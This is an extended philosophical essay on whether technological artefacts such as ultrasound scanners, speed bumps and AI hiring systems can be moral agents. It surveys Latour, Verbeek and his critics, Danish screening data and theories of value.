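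The desk shows why Latour needed this concession. There is nothing wrong with opening two drawers at once, so a mechanism can compel someone strictly without making him behave better. The seat belt seems more moral than the desk only because we already think drivers should protect themselves. Latour still holds that the moral law is in our apparatuses as well as in our hearts, but he now means mainly that people would behave differently without their things.

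He also distinguishes *intermediaries*, which pass on what somebody puts into them, from *mediators*, which change it. He counts speed bumps as mediators because nobody knows in advance everything they will do. He says towns install them for a simple purpose, but they can put somebody in hospital or lead to disputes that go as far as France's highest administrative court.

### Verbeek's argument

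Verbeek combines Latour's ideas with those of Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology. Ihde started from phenomenology, the study of how people experience the world, and observed that they now experience most of it through technology, from eyeglasses to mobile phones. His approach is known as postphenomenology. Verbeek uses the term *mediation* for the way technologies shape people's perceptions and actions.

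A radio telescope mediates perception. It detects radiation that no eye can see, so astronomers cannot compare the image with a direct view. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) repeats an example of mediated action. In some northern European countries, vacuum cleaners have such short tubes that they give men back pain. This discourages men from cleaning and reinforces assumptions about who does the housework.

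Verbeek's argument for including technologies in moral agency goes roughly as follows:

1. Technologies shape what people perceive and what they can do.
2. By doing this, they shape which moral questions people face and how people answer them.
3. Moral agency requires intentionality and freedom.
4. Intentionality and freedom, rightly understood, belong to people and technologies together.
5. So moral agency is spread over the combination of people and technologies.

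The first two steps are mostly claims about facts. The fourth is the most controversial. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) defends it separately for intentionality and for freedom.

In phenomenology, intentionality is the way people are directed towards the world, for example by perceiving something or intending to do something. Suppose a couple have never considered ending a pregnancy, and then a scan shows a serious heart defect. Whatever they now intend, they would not have intended it without the scan. Verbeek infers that the intention belongs to the couple and the technology together. He denies that people are the "prime mover" behind it, and he thinks we cannot always trace it back to what the designers or users wanted. The makers of the scanner, for instance, need not have had this couple's decision in mind.

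Freedom is harder to attribute to a combination. If being free means deciding without outside influence, people who live with technology are hardly ever free. Verbeek prefers an idea from the late work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how ancient Greeks and Romans dealt with sexual desire. They deliberately shaped how they lived with their passions rather than denying them. On this view, freedom lies in how people relate to the things that influence them. For example, a couple can use ultrasound only to learn the due date, or find out the risk of a disorder to prepare themselves but refuse further tests. They can also deliberately choose to have every test, or decline ultrasound altogether.

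This is an attractive account of freedom, but only the couple exercise that freedom. The scanner just provides something for them to take a position on. Freedom therefore belongs to the combination of couple and scanner only in the weak sense that this particular freedom could not exist without the technology.

### What Verbeek claims about the artefact alone

In *Can there be ethics in things?*, a page from a FutureLearn online course, Verbeek explains that technologies help to shape moral actions only within the relations people have with them. He says that mediation does not make technologies moral agents "in themselves", and that this type of agency could not exist without both people and things. A scanner contributes to expectant parents' moral agency when they look at its screen, but it has no share in any moral agency while it sits in a storeroom. Verbeek treats moral agency as the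 result of such connections, so he doesn't think that the parents' agency is fully formed before the encounter either.

Verbeek developed his position over several works. *What Things Do* (2005) mainly describes how things shape experience and action, but also discusses the moral side of this. The 2008 article on ultrasound considers whether scanners need "some form of moral agency" and concludes that one can argue for a distributed kind. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), as quoted by Arzroomchilar and Novotný, Verbeek sets out to develop "a notion of moral agency that does include material entities" while recognising how the human and nonhuman elements differ.

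The 2011 book therefore treats the artefact as part of what acts morally, whereas *What Things Do* treated it as an influence on moral conduct. Selinger, in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, finds that the later book expands the earlier theory without significantly revising it. That seems right about mediation, which works the same way in both books. But a reader could accept everything *What Things Do* claims about influence and still reject the later account of agency.

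Verbeek's wording sometimes suggests more than he argues for. In his 2011 book he writes that "nonhuman entities are bursting with morality", which sounds like a claim about things by themselves. His more careful statements are about people and things together.

### What an ultrasound scan does to a pregnancy

Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound, which turns reflected sound waves into a picture of the fetus. When he wrote about it in 2008, Dutch clinics offered every pregnant woman two scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, showed the age of the fetus and could measure the fold at the back of its neck, which helps estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, checked the whole body for defects. Dutch law permitted abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

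Verbeek argues that the picture presents the fetus as a person. The screen enlarges it to about the size of a newborn baby and shows it as if floating in space, without the mother's body around it. Parents can learn its sex and start using its name, and many put the printout in the baby album. In a passage of *Moralizing Technology* that Public Discourse quotes, Verbeek writes of his own experience that the scan "had reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

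The scan also presents the fetus as a patient. Software helps the obstetrician measure it and compare the results with normal values, so the parents learn about it partly as a set of risks. A defect they would once have discovered at birth becomes something they could have prevented. Verbeek says this turns expecting a child into choosing one.

The parents' roles also change. The mother used to know the fetus best, but now professionals know more. She also becomes an environment that might harm it, which gives others a reason to monitor how she lives. Fathers often feel more involved, partly because employers give them time off more readily for a scan than for a visit to the midwife.

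For Verbeek, the most important change is that both parents become decision-makers about the life of the fetus. They cannot easily escape this role, because refusing a scan that almost everybody has is also a decision. Even parents who only want to know the due date may end up studying the sonographer's face for signs of bad news.

According to Verbeek, measuring the fetus with ultrasound may encourage abortion by revealing a defect, while seeing it may discourage abortion by strengthening the parents' attachment. Some legislators have relied on the second effect. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require women to have a scan and be shown the images before an abortion, and finds that these laws presume seeing the fetus changes how a woman may act towards it.

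Verbeek gives little evidence that ultrasound scans affect actual decisions. He writes that the 20-week scan appears to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a cleft lip, but his only source for this is a Dutch newspaper. National statistics provide a better test.

### Danish births after 2004

In September 2004, the Danish health authorities recommended offering all pregnant women a first-trimester assessment of the risk of Down's syndrome. The assessment combines the woman's age, a blood test and an ultrasound measurement of the neck fold. Women with a high risk can then have an invasive test, in which a doctor takes a sample from the placenta or the amniotic fluid. The test gives a reliable diagnosis but can cause a miscarriage. Previously, the authorities had recommended offering invasive tests mainly to women aged 35 or over and to others with a known risk.

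*Impact of a new national screening policy for Down's syndrome in Denmark* (Ekelund, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2008) compared national figures from before and after the policy change. Denmark had about 65,000 births a year in this period.

| | Before the change | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Infants with Down's syndrome expected if nobody had prenatal tests | 121 (in 2000) | 135 |
| Infants born with Down's syndrome | 55–65 a year (2000–2004) | 32 |
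| Share of cases diagnosed before birth | 53–61% (2000–2004) | 79% |
| Invasive tests | 7,524 (in 2000) | 3,510 |

The number of infants born with Down's syndrome fell by about half, even though the expected number rose because the average age of mothers was rising. Most of the fall came quickly. There were only 31 such births in 2005, when some counties had not yet introduced the programme. This strongly suggests that the programme changed what parents did.

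It does not show how much of the change was due to ultrasound, because the assessment also used a blood test and Ekelund and colleagues had no comparison group of similar women without the programme. Attitudes in Denmark probably mattered too. According to *Reasons for non-participation in malformation scans in Denmark*, participation in prenatal diagnosis was high even before 2004, and most Danes regard screening favourably. Denmark's neighbours had access to the same technology but used it differently. In 2004, Denmark had a national policy of offering Down's screening to all women, but the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden did not, according to *Survey of prenatal screening policies in Europe for structural malformations*.

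These figures seem to weaken one of Verbeek's criticisms of screening. He argues that parents who want certainty accept a risk of losing a healthy fetus, and that this risk is often greater than the risk of Down's syndrome. Ekelund and colleagues put the risk of miscarriage from an invasive test at 1%. At that rate, such tests would have caused about 75 miscarriages in 2000 but only 35 in 2006. Among women with a high-risk result, about one in 16 was carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome in 2005, and one in 20 in 2006, so their average risk of having an affected fetus was well above the 1% risk of miscarriage. Verbeek is still right about some women. A woman with a 1 in 200 risk of Down's syndrome counted as high-risk, but she was more likely to miscarry because of the test than to have an affected child.

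The figures also show that women responded differently to the same kind of result. In 2005, 318 of the 1,706 women who received a high-risk result did not have an invasive test. In 2006, 195 of 1,899 did not. Because of the programme, all of these women had to decide whether to have the test, and most of them had it.

*A Qualitative Study of Parental Decision‐Making Following a Prenatal Diagnosis*, which concerns a different chromosomal condition, reports that Danish parents usually see a specialist for counselling before they decide. When the parents in that study were expecting, women could have an abortion on request until the end of the 12th week and needed a regional board's approval after that. Latour would see this as support for his view, because the outcome depends on a long chain of people, machines, laws and offices.

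The Danish data therefore support the first two steps of Verbeek's argument, at least for screening programmes as a whole. They provide little evidence about whether parents see the fetus as a person or a patient, because Ekelund and colleagues counted births and tests and did not study perceptions. Researchers could investigate this by letting some couples watch the screen during a scan and giving others the same results only in words.

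No such study could establish that moral agency is spread over parents and scanners. The fall in births fits the claim that the parents alone decided, with new information and options, but it also fits the claim that the parents and the technology formed an agent that decided. A new abortion law might have changed the number of births just as much, and few people would conclude that the law was part of a moral agent. Verbeek needs his accounts of intentionality and freedom to get from influence to agency, and more data would not strengthen those accounts.

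### What designers can do with this

Verbeek's advice to designers does not depend on his view of agency. If artefacts influence people's conduct whether or not anyone intends it, designers should find out what that influence is and ask whether it is good. Verbeek says the ethics of technology usually concentrates on risks, such as whether ultrasound could harm the fetus. He thinks it matters at least as much that ultrasound turns parents into decision-makers. He would also like philosophers to work with designers and engineers while a technology is being developed.

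The risk threshold in Denmark's screening programme was a design choice with moral consequences. Whoever set it was deciding how many parents would face a decision about invasive testing, even if it looked like a technical setting. Between 2004 and 2006, the risk above which a woman was offered the test varied between counties, from 1 in 250 to 1 in 400. A woman with a risk of 1 in 350 would therefore have had to decide about the test in some counties but not in others. A stricter threshold misses more cases, while a more generous one leads to more tests and so to more miscarriages. From January 2007 the whole country used 1 in 300.

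Clinics could also ask parents before the scan whether they want the neck fold measured, or show the fetus at its actual size next to the enlarged picture. The Danish guidelines already allow the risk assessment only when a woman has made an informed choice to have it, but in two counties just 2% declined it in 2005. Nearly all the women may have wanted it, but it may also be difficult to refuse the test once it has become normal, as Verbeek's analysis would suggest.

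Designers can also use mediation deliberately. Selinger describes one of Verbeek's favourite examples, a couch made for the Dutch design group Eternally Yours, which wanted people to stop throwing away usable furniture. A pattern stitched into the upholstery gradually appears as the velour wears. Owners may become attached to the couch as it ages and keep it longer.

A script's effect depends on its surroundings. Verbeek suggests that a plastic coffee cup invites people to throw it away only in a culture that considers plastic worthless. Users can also resist. Latour says he had his mechanics disconnect a sensor that stopped his car from starting until he fastened his seat belt, and that engineers responded with a belt that closed around the driver automatically. He also describes a lock in Berlin that will not release a tenant's key until the tenant has locked the door again from the other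 side. It works well, but a tenant can turn the key while the door is open, and the bolt then keeps the door from closing. Designers are unlikely to foresee every such use, so they need to check how people actually use what they have made.

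## Does influence on people make an artefact a moral agent?

Verbeek's critics mostly accept that a scanner or a speed bump changes what people do, but they deny that this makes it part of a moral agent. *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (Peterson and Spahn, 2010) begins with a suicide attack on the Moscow metro in March 2010 that killed 39 people. According to the police, one of the two bombers was a 17-year-old. People may disagree about how to divide the blame between her and those who helped her, but hardly anyone would assign any of it to the bomb.

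Peterson and Spahn find three premises in Verbeek's work:

1. Artefacts actively help to shape how people perceive, act and live.
2. People and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have intentionality.

Verbeek concludes that moral agency is spread over people and artefacts, but he does not spell out how his premises fit together. Peterson and Spahn point out that the second premise could support the conclusion on its own, because if people are moral agents and nothing separates them from their tools, the agency extends to the tools.

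### A thermal camera, a satellite and an Alpine path

Peterson and Spahn object to the word "actively" in the first premise. A thermal camera shows where a house is losing heat but hides the true colour of its front door. Engineers designed revolving doors to keep out the wind, but the doors also keep out people in wheelchairs. Peterson and Spahn accept that such effects are important and often hard to foresee, but they say the camera and the door are passive, and the active party is whoever decided to make or sell them.

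They are right that Verbeek's examples don't require the word "actively". But their alternative doesn't fit the revolving door perfectly, because the designer probably never decided to exclude anyone. We have to explain the exclusion by the door's shape as well as the designer's choices. Even so, the door is no more active than a wall that shades a neighbour's garden.

The second premise is false if we take it literally. If all humans died out tomorrow, a solar-powered satellite would still exist for decades. Perhaps Verbeek means that a technology includes the knowledge of how to use it, which would disappear with us. But our knowledge of Saturn would disappear too, and Saturn still exists separately from us.

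Peterson and Spahn think the most promising reading is a third one, on which technology helps settle what counts as a subject and what as an object, as when ultrasound presents a fetus as a patient. They object that this confuses how people come to hold a belief with whether the belief is justified. Heavy drinking also changes how the world looks to the drinker, but it doesn't change the world itself. Many people's moral opinions depend partly on what the Pope says, whether they follow him or react against him, but they and the Pope are still separate.

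The comparison with the Pope works well. The one with alcohol is less fair, because a scan can reveal a real heart defect. Being a patient also depends partly on what doctors can do, so ultrasound can make a fetus a patient, not just make it look like one. This changes how people treat the fetus, but it doesn't merge the parents with the scanner.

Verbeek supports the third premise with an example from Don Ihde. A fountain pen makes people write slowly, which gives them time to think about each sentence, while a word processor makes it easy to go back and change words. Verbeek concludes that these tools have intentionality, because each promotes a certain way of writing. Peterson and Spahn agree that the tools have this influence but reject calling it intentionality. They argue that a path built through an Alpine valley also promotes a certain route but has no intentions. They add that the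 telephone's inventor designed it for people who were hard of hearing, and that its later success shows that people found another use for it, not that it had a purpose of its own.

Peterson and Spahn conclude that artefacts are neutral tools with at most instrumental value. Their Weak Neutrality Thesis holds that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects, but can sometimes change the moral evaluation of an action. For example, they imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase to kill ten million people with an atomic bomb. Pressing the button is wrong if the bomb is there but, they say, need not be wrong if the suitcase is empty.

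Many people would disagree about the empty suitcase, because the terrorist meant to kill just as many people in both cases. A different example supports the thesis better. A man who can't swim walks past someone drowning in a canal. Walking past is much worse if he knows there is a lifebuoy on the bank. The lifebuoy is not an agent, but it changes what he ought to do, so it is odd to call it neutral.

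### Verbeek's reply

In *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, Verbeek (2014) recalls that somebody at almost every lecture would ask whether he thought we should blame cars for traffic accidents. He answers that his critics confuse being involved in moral agency with being a moral agent. He compares their resistance to the wounded pride that, according to Freud, people felt when Copernicus and Darwin gave humanity a humbler place. Wounded pride may explain why some listeners were upset, but it doesn't resolve the problems raised by the satellite and path examples.

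Verbeek does answer a similar argument, published by Peterson in 2012. Peterson pointed out that a mountain affects what climbers decide, yet it would be absurd to credit the mountain with intentions. He concluded that artefacts can only carry the intentions of their designers. Verbeek replies that he never said technologies have intentions, only that they help to shape people's intentions. He adds that this influence can go beyond anyone's plans. Ultrasound, for example, changed decisions about abortion, although nobody developed it for that purpose.

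The point about ultrasound is a good reply to anyone who thinks artefacts are morally important only because of what their designers intended. But it doesn't cover the mountain, which also shapes people's intentions without anyone having planned it. If this kind of influence is enough to include ultrasound in the realm of moral agency, Verbeek needs a reason to exclude the mountain. He does say that artefacts have an "intentional future", because people can redesign them with their influence in mind. This is a real difference, but it concerns what people can do with the two things, and people can also respond to a mountain's influence, for example by fencing off a dangerous ridge.

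Verbeek has a better case for shared intentions in deep brain stimulation, in which doctors place an electrode in the brain. One patient with Parkinson's disease improved markedly but also became uninhibited, had affairs and spent too much money. He did not really notice the change until his doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. With the device off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could keep it on and be protected from himself.

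Verbeek calls the man's intentions the product of something half human and half technology. That is plausible as a claim about what caused them, since he wanted different things depending on whether the device was on. But a drug could have had the same effect, and few people would call the drug part of an agent. The man also made the most important decision, about how to live with the device, while it was off.

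On the second premise, Verbeek now says that he rejects only a *radical separation* of people from things and still distinguishes between them. This answers the satellite objection, but the premise can no longer support the conclusion alone, because two things can be distinct and closely connected while only one of them is an agent.

Verbeek makes a similar concession when he discusses blame. Illies and Meijers objected that if a murderer and his pistol form one accountable agent, we should put the pistol in prison too. Verbeek answers that the pistol can help shape the murder without being open to blame. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that having a share in moral agency brings no share of the blame, and it is hard to see what having such a share then adds to having influence.

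Coeckelbergh had already raised this problem in 2009, objecting that influencing people is not enough to make a thing responsible. In his reply, Verbeek agrees. Coeckelbergh also objects that Verbeek's account cannot explain why a humanoid robot strikes us differently from a speed bump. Both may slow us down, but somebody who bumps into the robot might apologise to it. Verbeek could say that the robot influences us through its face and voice, and the speed bump through the car's suspension. That would describe the difference, but if both have the same share in moral agency, moral agency does not explain it.

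### The intentions behind a landmine

One can reject Verbeek's conclusion and still think that "neutral tool" is an incomplete description of an artefact. Johnson objects to philosophers who class machines with natural objects because both behave mechanically. Someone designed the machine to behave as it does. A search engine returns a list of pages in response to words because its designers made it do so. A stick also responds predictably when pushed, but nobody designed it to.

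Johnson holds that a moral agent must form an intending to act, and she denies that computers do. She still says that an artefact has intentionality, because its designers have *poised* it to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. This intentionality comes from the designers and stays inactive until a user activates it. Acting with an artefact therefore involves three kinds of intentionality, the designer's, the artefact's and the user's, and we can examine any of them morally.

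Her main example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later, a child steps on it and dies. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill the child, and no human was controlling the mine at the time. But the designer built it to explode under enough pressure from any source, and the soldiers chose where to put it. We can ask why someone designed a mine that a child as well as a soldier could set off, but we can't ask this about a falling rock that kills a child, because nobody designed the rock.

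Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. It learns which technique works best on which kind of machine, so eventually its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. She thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns the way its designer programmed it to. People who release something they don't fully understand are taking a risk, and they should be careful about doing so.

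The example is easy for Johnson's account because the program's whole purpose is harmful. The account has more difficulty with unintended harm. A revolving door is poised to keep out the wind, but it also keeps out wheelchairs, and nothing in its intentionality is directed at them. We can still criticise the designer for not thinking of wheelchairs, but the door's own intentionality doesn't help us do so.

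Brey objects to the claim, which he finds in earlier work by Johnson and Thomas Powers, that artefacts have intentional states. A speed bump has what the philosopher John Searle calls derived intentionality, because its intentionality comes from the people who made it. But it would be false to say that a car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to, since that intention belonged to the designers and the traffic authorities. Johnson's 2006 account is less open to this objection because it explicitly denies that artefacts have mental states. But the intentionality it attributes to them is little more than a function that somebody gave them on purpose.

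### Changing what people can do

The lifebuoy made a moral difference because it gave the man on the bank another option. Illies and Meijers (2009) built an account around this kind of effect in *Artefacts without agency*. They use the term *action scheme* for the set of actions open to a person in a given situation, each with a certain attractiveness. In a later version, *Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes* (2014), they explain that physical conditions, social arrangements and the person's own beliefs and desires all shape the scheme. A speed bump normally makes fast driving less attractive, but it may make it more attractive to a woman who is furious with her husband and driving his precious car.

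Energy-saving light bulbs illustrate the analysis. Illies and Meijers say that these bulbs were supposed to reduce consumption but seem to have encouraged people to leave lights on for longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a household replaces a 60-watt bulb with a 12-watt one, and that electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Somebody going to bed can switch the hall light off or leave it on for eight hours. Leaving it on costs about 14 cents with the old bulb and about 3 cents with the new one. The new bulb therefore makes leaving the light on much more attractive, although both actions were available before.

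If the household used to have the light on for four hours a day, it used 240 watt-hours. The new bulb would use only 48 in the same time, saving 192. If the household now leaves it on for 12 hours, it uses 144 watt-hours and loses half the saving. The designers could have asked in advance how people would respond to cheaper light. Illies and Meijers suggest a bulb that goes off when the room is empty, which would remove the wasteful option. A campaign about saving energy would instead make switching off more attractive.

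Illies and Meijers distinguish *first-order responsibility* for what we do from *second-order responsibility* for how we change the options open to others or ourselves. Engineers who develop ultrasound have second-order responsibility for giving parents new decisions to make, but the parents remain responsible for what they decide.

Peterson and Spahn object that an option nobody takes cannot make a situation better. Suppose that, besides the gas they used for mass murder, the Nazis had a much less harmful one that they never used. On Illies and Meijers's view, the situation with both gases would be morally better, which seems absurd. If anything, the murderers would be worse for having rejected the less harmful gas.

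Illies and Meijers's 2014 version still counts one set of options as better than another if the only difference is an added option that is morally preferable. Putting a first-aid kit in every car improves what drivers can do for the injured, but if a driver leaves the kit in the boot and watches somebody bleed, the outcome is no better and his conduct is worse. Illies and Meijers could avoid the absurdity of calling this an improvement by saying more clearly that they are comparing the options before anyone chooses.

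Peterson and Spahn also think it is a category mistake to call a set of actions morally good or bad. Every book in a library may be green, but that doesn't make the set of books green. Illies and Meijers answer that we need to consider the whole set to describe a moral dilemma. In Sophocles's play, Antigone has only two options, and each violates a sacred duty. Similarly, it is worse if a runaway trolley will kill somebody whatever the driver does than if the driver has a third, harmless option. This answer seems right, and it doesn't require sets to have mysterious properties, because we can say that it is worse to have only terrible choices.

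Peterson and Spahn's last objection is that artefacts are not the only things that affect action schemes. A carbon-fibre yacht makes it easier to sail from Syracuse to Athens, but a storm or a new volcanic island can change a sailor's options just as much. Illies and Meijers accept this and reply that responsibility arises only where human action is involved. Engineers are responsible for designing a nuclear power station that leaves its operators enough options after an earthquake, even though nobody is responsible for the earthquake itself.

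In *Action Schemes*, Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011) claimed that the 2009 version was internally inconsistent. Part of the dispute is about whether action schemes are things in their own right that can motivate people. Illies and Meijers reply that a scheme is only a list of options, and that people's beliefs, desires and emotions motivate them.

### Moral factors

An action scheme describes the choices of a person or a group. Brey looks at whole arrangements of people and things, and calls anything in an arrangement that helps to fix a moral outcome or somebody's moral conduct a *moral factor*. People can be moral factors too. He distinguishes the factors in several ways:

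- A *positive* factor helps to uphold a moral principle, and a *negative* one works against it.
- An *intentional* factor is one that somebody meant to contribute in this way, and an *accidental* one merely happens to.
- A *behaviour-oriented* factor influences how people act, and an *outcome-oriented* one contributes to a result that we can judge morally.

If the principle is that people should drive safely, a speed bump is a positive and intentional factor. A pothole that slows cars is positive but accidental. Oil on the road is negative, but intentional only if somebody poured it there to make driving less safe. These all affect behaviour or safety on the road, whereas a computer network that randomly gives some users extra bandwidth is outcome-oriented, because it produces an unfair result without changing how anyone behaves.

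The labels always depend on the principle. The speed bump that protects schoolchildren also delays ambulances, so it is a negative factor if the principle is that injured people should get help quickly. Brey's labels don't rank these effects by importance, but they let us say that an artefact is morally good in one respect and bad in another, which is difficult if we only ask whether it is an agent.

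Brey wants to keep the usual meaning of "moral agent" for practical reasons. We can reason with a person who drives too fast, or try to persuade her, but we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. He would use what he calls structural ethics to improve arrangements of people and things, alongside the familiar ethics of individuals and their choices.

### A car that won't start

The three accounts differ less in their verdicts than in what they draw attention to. Suppose a car won't start until the driver has fastened the seat belt. A driver who normally ignores her belt on short trips now wears it. One day the buckle jams while she is trying to escape a forest fire.

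| | The short trip | The forest fire |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | The car does what its designers poised it to do when it receives a signal from the buckle | The car behaves as designed, and we ask whether the designers took a careless risk |
| Illies and Meijers | Driving without a belt is no longer an option, unless she tampers with the car | The car has removed her best means of escape |
| Brey | The car is a positive, intentional factor for road safety | The car is a negative, accidental factor for saving her life |

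We can criticise the car without calling it an agent. On Johnson's account, we look to the people who designed the car and don't treat the jammed buckle as mere bad luck. Brey's account also covers the rest of the arrangement, such as the police who check belts and a mechanic who might disconnect the sensor.

Illies and Meijers's account is probably the most useful to a designer. Brey's own example is a car that flashes a warning when somebody isn't wearing a belt. He would label both the warning light and the locked ignition positive, intentional and behaviour-oriented. But they affect action schemes very differently, because the light makes driving without a belt less pleasant, while the locked ignition rules it out. That difference could decide whether the driver survives the fire. A designer who noticed it might add an override that starts the car after 20 seconds, a delay annoying enough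 to discourage most people on an ordinary day.

### Whether anything is lost with the word "agent"

Much of what Verbeek wanted can be kept without calling artefacts moral agents, including his advice to designers, which never depended on that label. Brey's accidental factors and Illies and Meijers's action schemes both allow for effects that nobody intended. Brey, Illies and Meijers could all accept Verbeek's description of how ultrasound affects parents and make much the same recommendations to clinics.

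The dispute about artefacts is therefore largely about wording. Verbeek says that things are not moral agents but have a share in moral agency. Johnson says that computers are not moral agents by themselves but can be "components of moral agency". It is hard to think of a case where these statements would lead to different judgements about a machine.

The dispute about people is substantive. Verbeek says that human beings don't have moral agency on their own either, because it results only from their connections with things. Illies and Meijers object that he ignores the ability to reason about what is right, which the murderer has and the pistol lacks. Verbeek replies in a footnote that he could treat moral reasoning as he treats intentionality and freedom, by showing that it too results from an interplay between people and things.

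That would show that people's reasoning depends on things, as it often does, but a thing can contribute to someone's reasoning without sharing in their moral agency. A woman walking across an empty field might decide to forgive her brother. Verbeek could say that books and letters have shaped how she thinks about forgiveness. But her breakfast also helped make the decision possible, and it has no share in her moral agency. Verbeek's critics can agree with him if he means only that people never develop or use their moral abilities in isolation from things. If he means that the woman has no moral abilities of her own, he needs a stronger argument than the fact that things influence her.

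Brey's practical test gives a further reason to drop the word "agent". He thinks a concept is useful if it brings out something important without hiding something else important. Verbeek's audiences kept asking him whether we should blame cars. Verbeek may be right that they misunderstood him, but the misunderstanding was so regular that the word probably caused it, since people expect an agent to have reasons and to answer for what it does.

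### AI systems that act with little supervision

This advice is easy to accept for speed bumps and scanners but harder to accept for machine learning, because the designers of a program may not know what it has learnt. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues nevertheless argue that only human beings should count as moral agents. One of their examples is a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon eventually shut it down after failing to fully prevent the discrimination.

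Fritz and colleagues criticise Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek for including the behaviour of computers in moral agency. They want separate terms for what people do and what computers cause, so that neither hides the other. The criticism is fair to Verbeek's wording. It is less fair to Johnson's 2006 article, where she denies that computers can be moral agents by themselves, although she writes that designer, artefact and user "acted as one".

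The example also shows a gap in Johnson's account. Programs like this one often learn from earlier human decisions, such as how recruiters rated previous applicants. Those recruiters may have contributed to the bias without designing or using the program. A description limited to designer, artefact and user would leave them out, but Brey could include them as accidental negative factors.

Action schemes have a different limitation. If the program only rates applicants, a recruiter still chooses whom to interview, and we can ask how the ratings change the recruiter's options. But suppose a company lets an AI agent read the applications and send the rejections itself. No person chooses to reject a particular applicant. The manager can still switch the system off, and the company has changed the applicants' options. But to explain why the system rejected this applicant and not another, we have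 to consider the system's own options and how it selects among them.

Illies and Meijers recognise that some advanced artefacts are becoming more like agents, and leave open whether people will one day attribute moral agency to them. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a system that can weigh moral considerations but has neither free will nor feelings. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri objected in 2026 that making important decisions does not show any understanding of justice, which is a reason not to go further than this. For Brey, the system that rejects applicants would be a quasi-moral agent only if it could weigh reasons such as fairness to them. Rejecting 10,000 people instead of ten would make the system a more important moral factor, but would not bring it closer to being an agent.

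## Artefacts as moral because people value them or design values into them

An artefact that is not an agent can still be valuable, and people can have moral reasons to look after it. The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani starts from the value people give to things. Other philosophers argue that designers can build a value into an artefact before anyone uses it.

### Respecting people as things

Kant held that things have a price, meaning that something else can replace them, while persons have dignity and are irreplaceable. We may therefore use things merely as means, but never persons. In *Morality in a Technological World* (2007), Magnani observes that people now treat many things, including animals and whole ecosystems, with a respect once reserved for persons, and that some things are treated with more dignity than many people are. He proposes a new maxim, "respecting people as things", which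 asks us to give people some of the care that valued things already receive.

Magnani's best example, in *Technological Artifacts as Moral Carriers and Mediators* (2005), is a library book. Librarians in wealthy countries count its loans, check its condition, repair it and eventually replace it. A person may have the same knowledge, but no comparable rules require anyone to look after what that person knows.

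The comparison is fair as a criticism of how societies neglect skilled people, but it would be a poor basis for respect. Libraries throw out books that nobody borrows, and somebody with severe dementia may have little knowledge left that others can use. If respect depended on carrying knowledge, we would owe that person less. Magnani can avoid this result because he doesn't want to replace Kant's principle. In a summary of his project, he says he aims both to respect people as things and to treat them as ends.

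Things also have a second role in Magnani's theory, as *moral mediators*. These are external objects or arrangements that take over part of a moral task, or that give people moral information they could not easily get by thinking. The numbered tickets in a bakery help customers behave well without working out who came first. When social workers move an abused child to a new home, the home can help the child form new feelings about adults. Magnani also counts a kitchen vase, because somebody who handles household objects with care is more likely to seem conscientious towards people.

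This category is very broad, and Magnani broadens it further by treating moral agents and moral patients as special cases of moral mediators. We therefore learn little from calling something a mediator until we know which moral task it helps with.

### What Coeckelbergh's reading leaves out

Coeckelbergh discusses Magnani in one paragraph and a few later remarks, and takes him to call things moral because people transfer value to them. Some of Magnani's examples fit this reading well. Magnani says that the *Mona Lisa* has no free will or intentions, and that its value comes from how it interacts with people and how they respond to it. An old t-shirt can become precious because it was the first present from a girlfriend.

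The bakery tickets don't fit this category, because they matter for what they do to the people in the queue. Delegating moral tasks to artefacts is a main theme of Magnani's 2005 paper, which counts against Coeckelbergh's objection that Magnani does not take seriously the morally relevant things artefacts do. Magnani even says in the paper that artefacts can be agents of moral actions, though without responsibility, free will or emotions like ours. He therefore makes one claim about the value people give to things and a separate one about the moral tasks people hand over to them. The second is close to Latour's idea of delegation.

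The claim about value is also ambiguous, because people can come to value something either by recognising worth it already has or by giving it new worth. Only the second supports the idea that a thing is moral *because* people value it. Magnani writes that as Western societies gained knowledge, they ascribed new kinds of value to women, and he mentions that many people thought Mary Wollstonecraft's 1792 book on women's rights absurd. If he means that society gave women their worth, then they had less of it before, which is surely false. Women already had that worth, and other people failed to recognise it. The t-shirt, by contrast, had no special value until the girlfriend gave it as a present.

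Magnani calls the value of the t-shirt "intrinsic". This is also confusing, because an identical shirt from a shop would not have it.

### Lincoln's pen and Princess Diana's dress

*Two Distinctions in Goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) draws two distinctions between kinds of value. The first separates *intrinsic* value, which a thing has in itself, from *extrinsic* value, which it gets from some other source. The second separates *final* value, which a thing has for its own sake, from *instrumental* value, which it has for the sake of something else. According to Langton (2007), Korsgaard thinks moral philosophy has become confused by failing to observe these distinctions. Philosophers often assumed that whatever is valuable for its own sake must be valuable in itself, so they overlooked things whose value is both final and extrinsic.

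Korsgaard's own example is a mink coat. It keeps out the cold, but people who want one would not exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka were warmer. They want the coat partly for its own sake, though they would never have thought of coats if people did not feel the cold.

In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan argues that the value a thing has for its own sake may sometimes depend partly on its instrumental value. His example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, the order that freed slaves in the rebel states. Although nobody needs the pen for signing anything now, Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value it for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. An otherwise identical pen that Lincoln had not used would not have this value.

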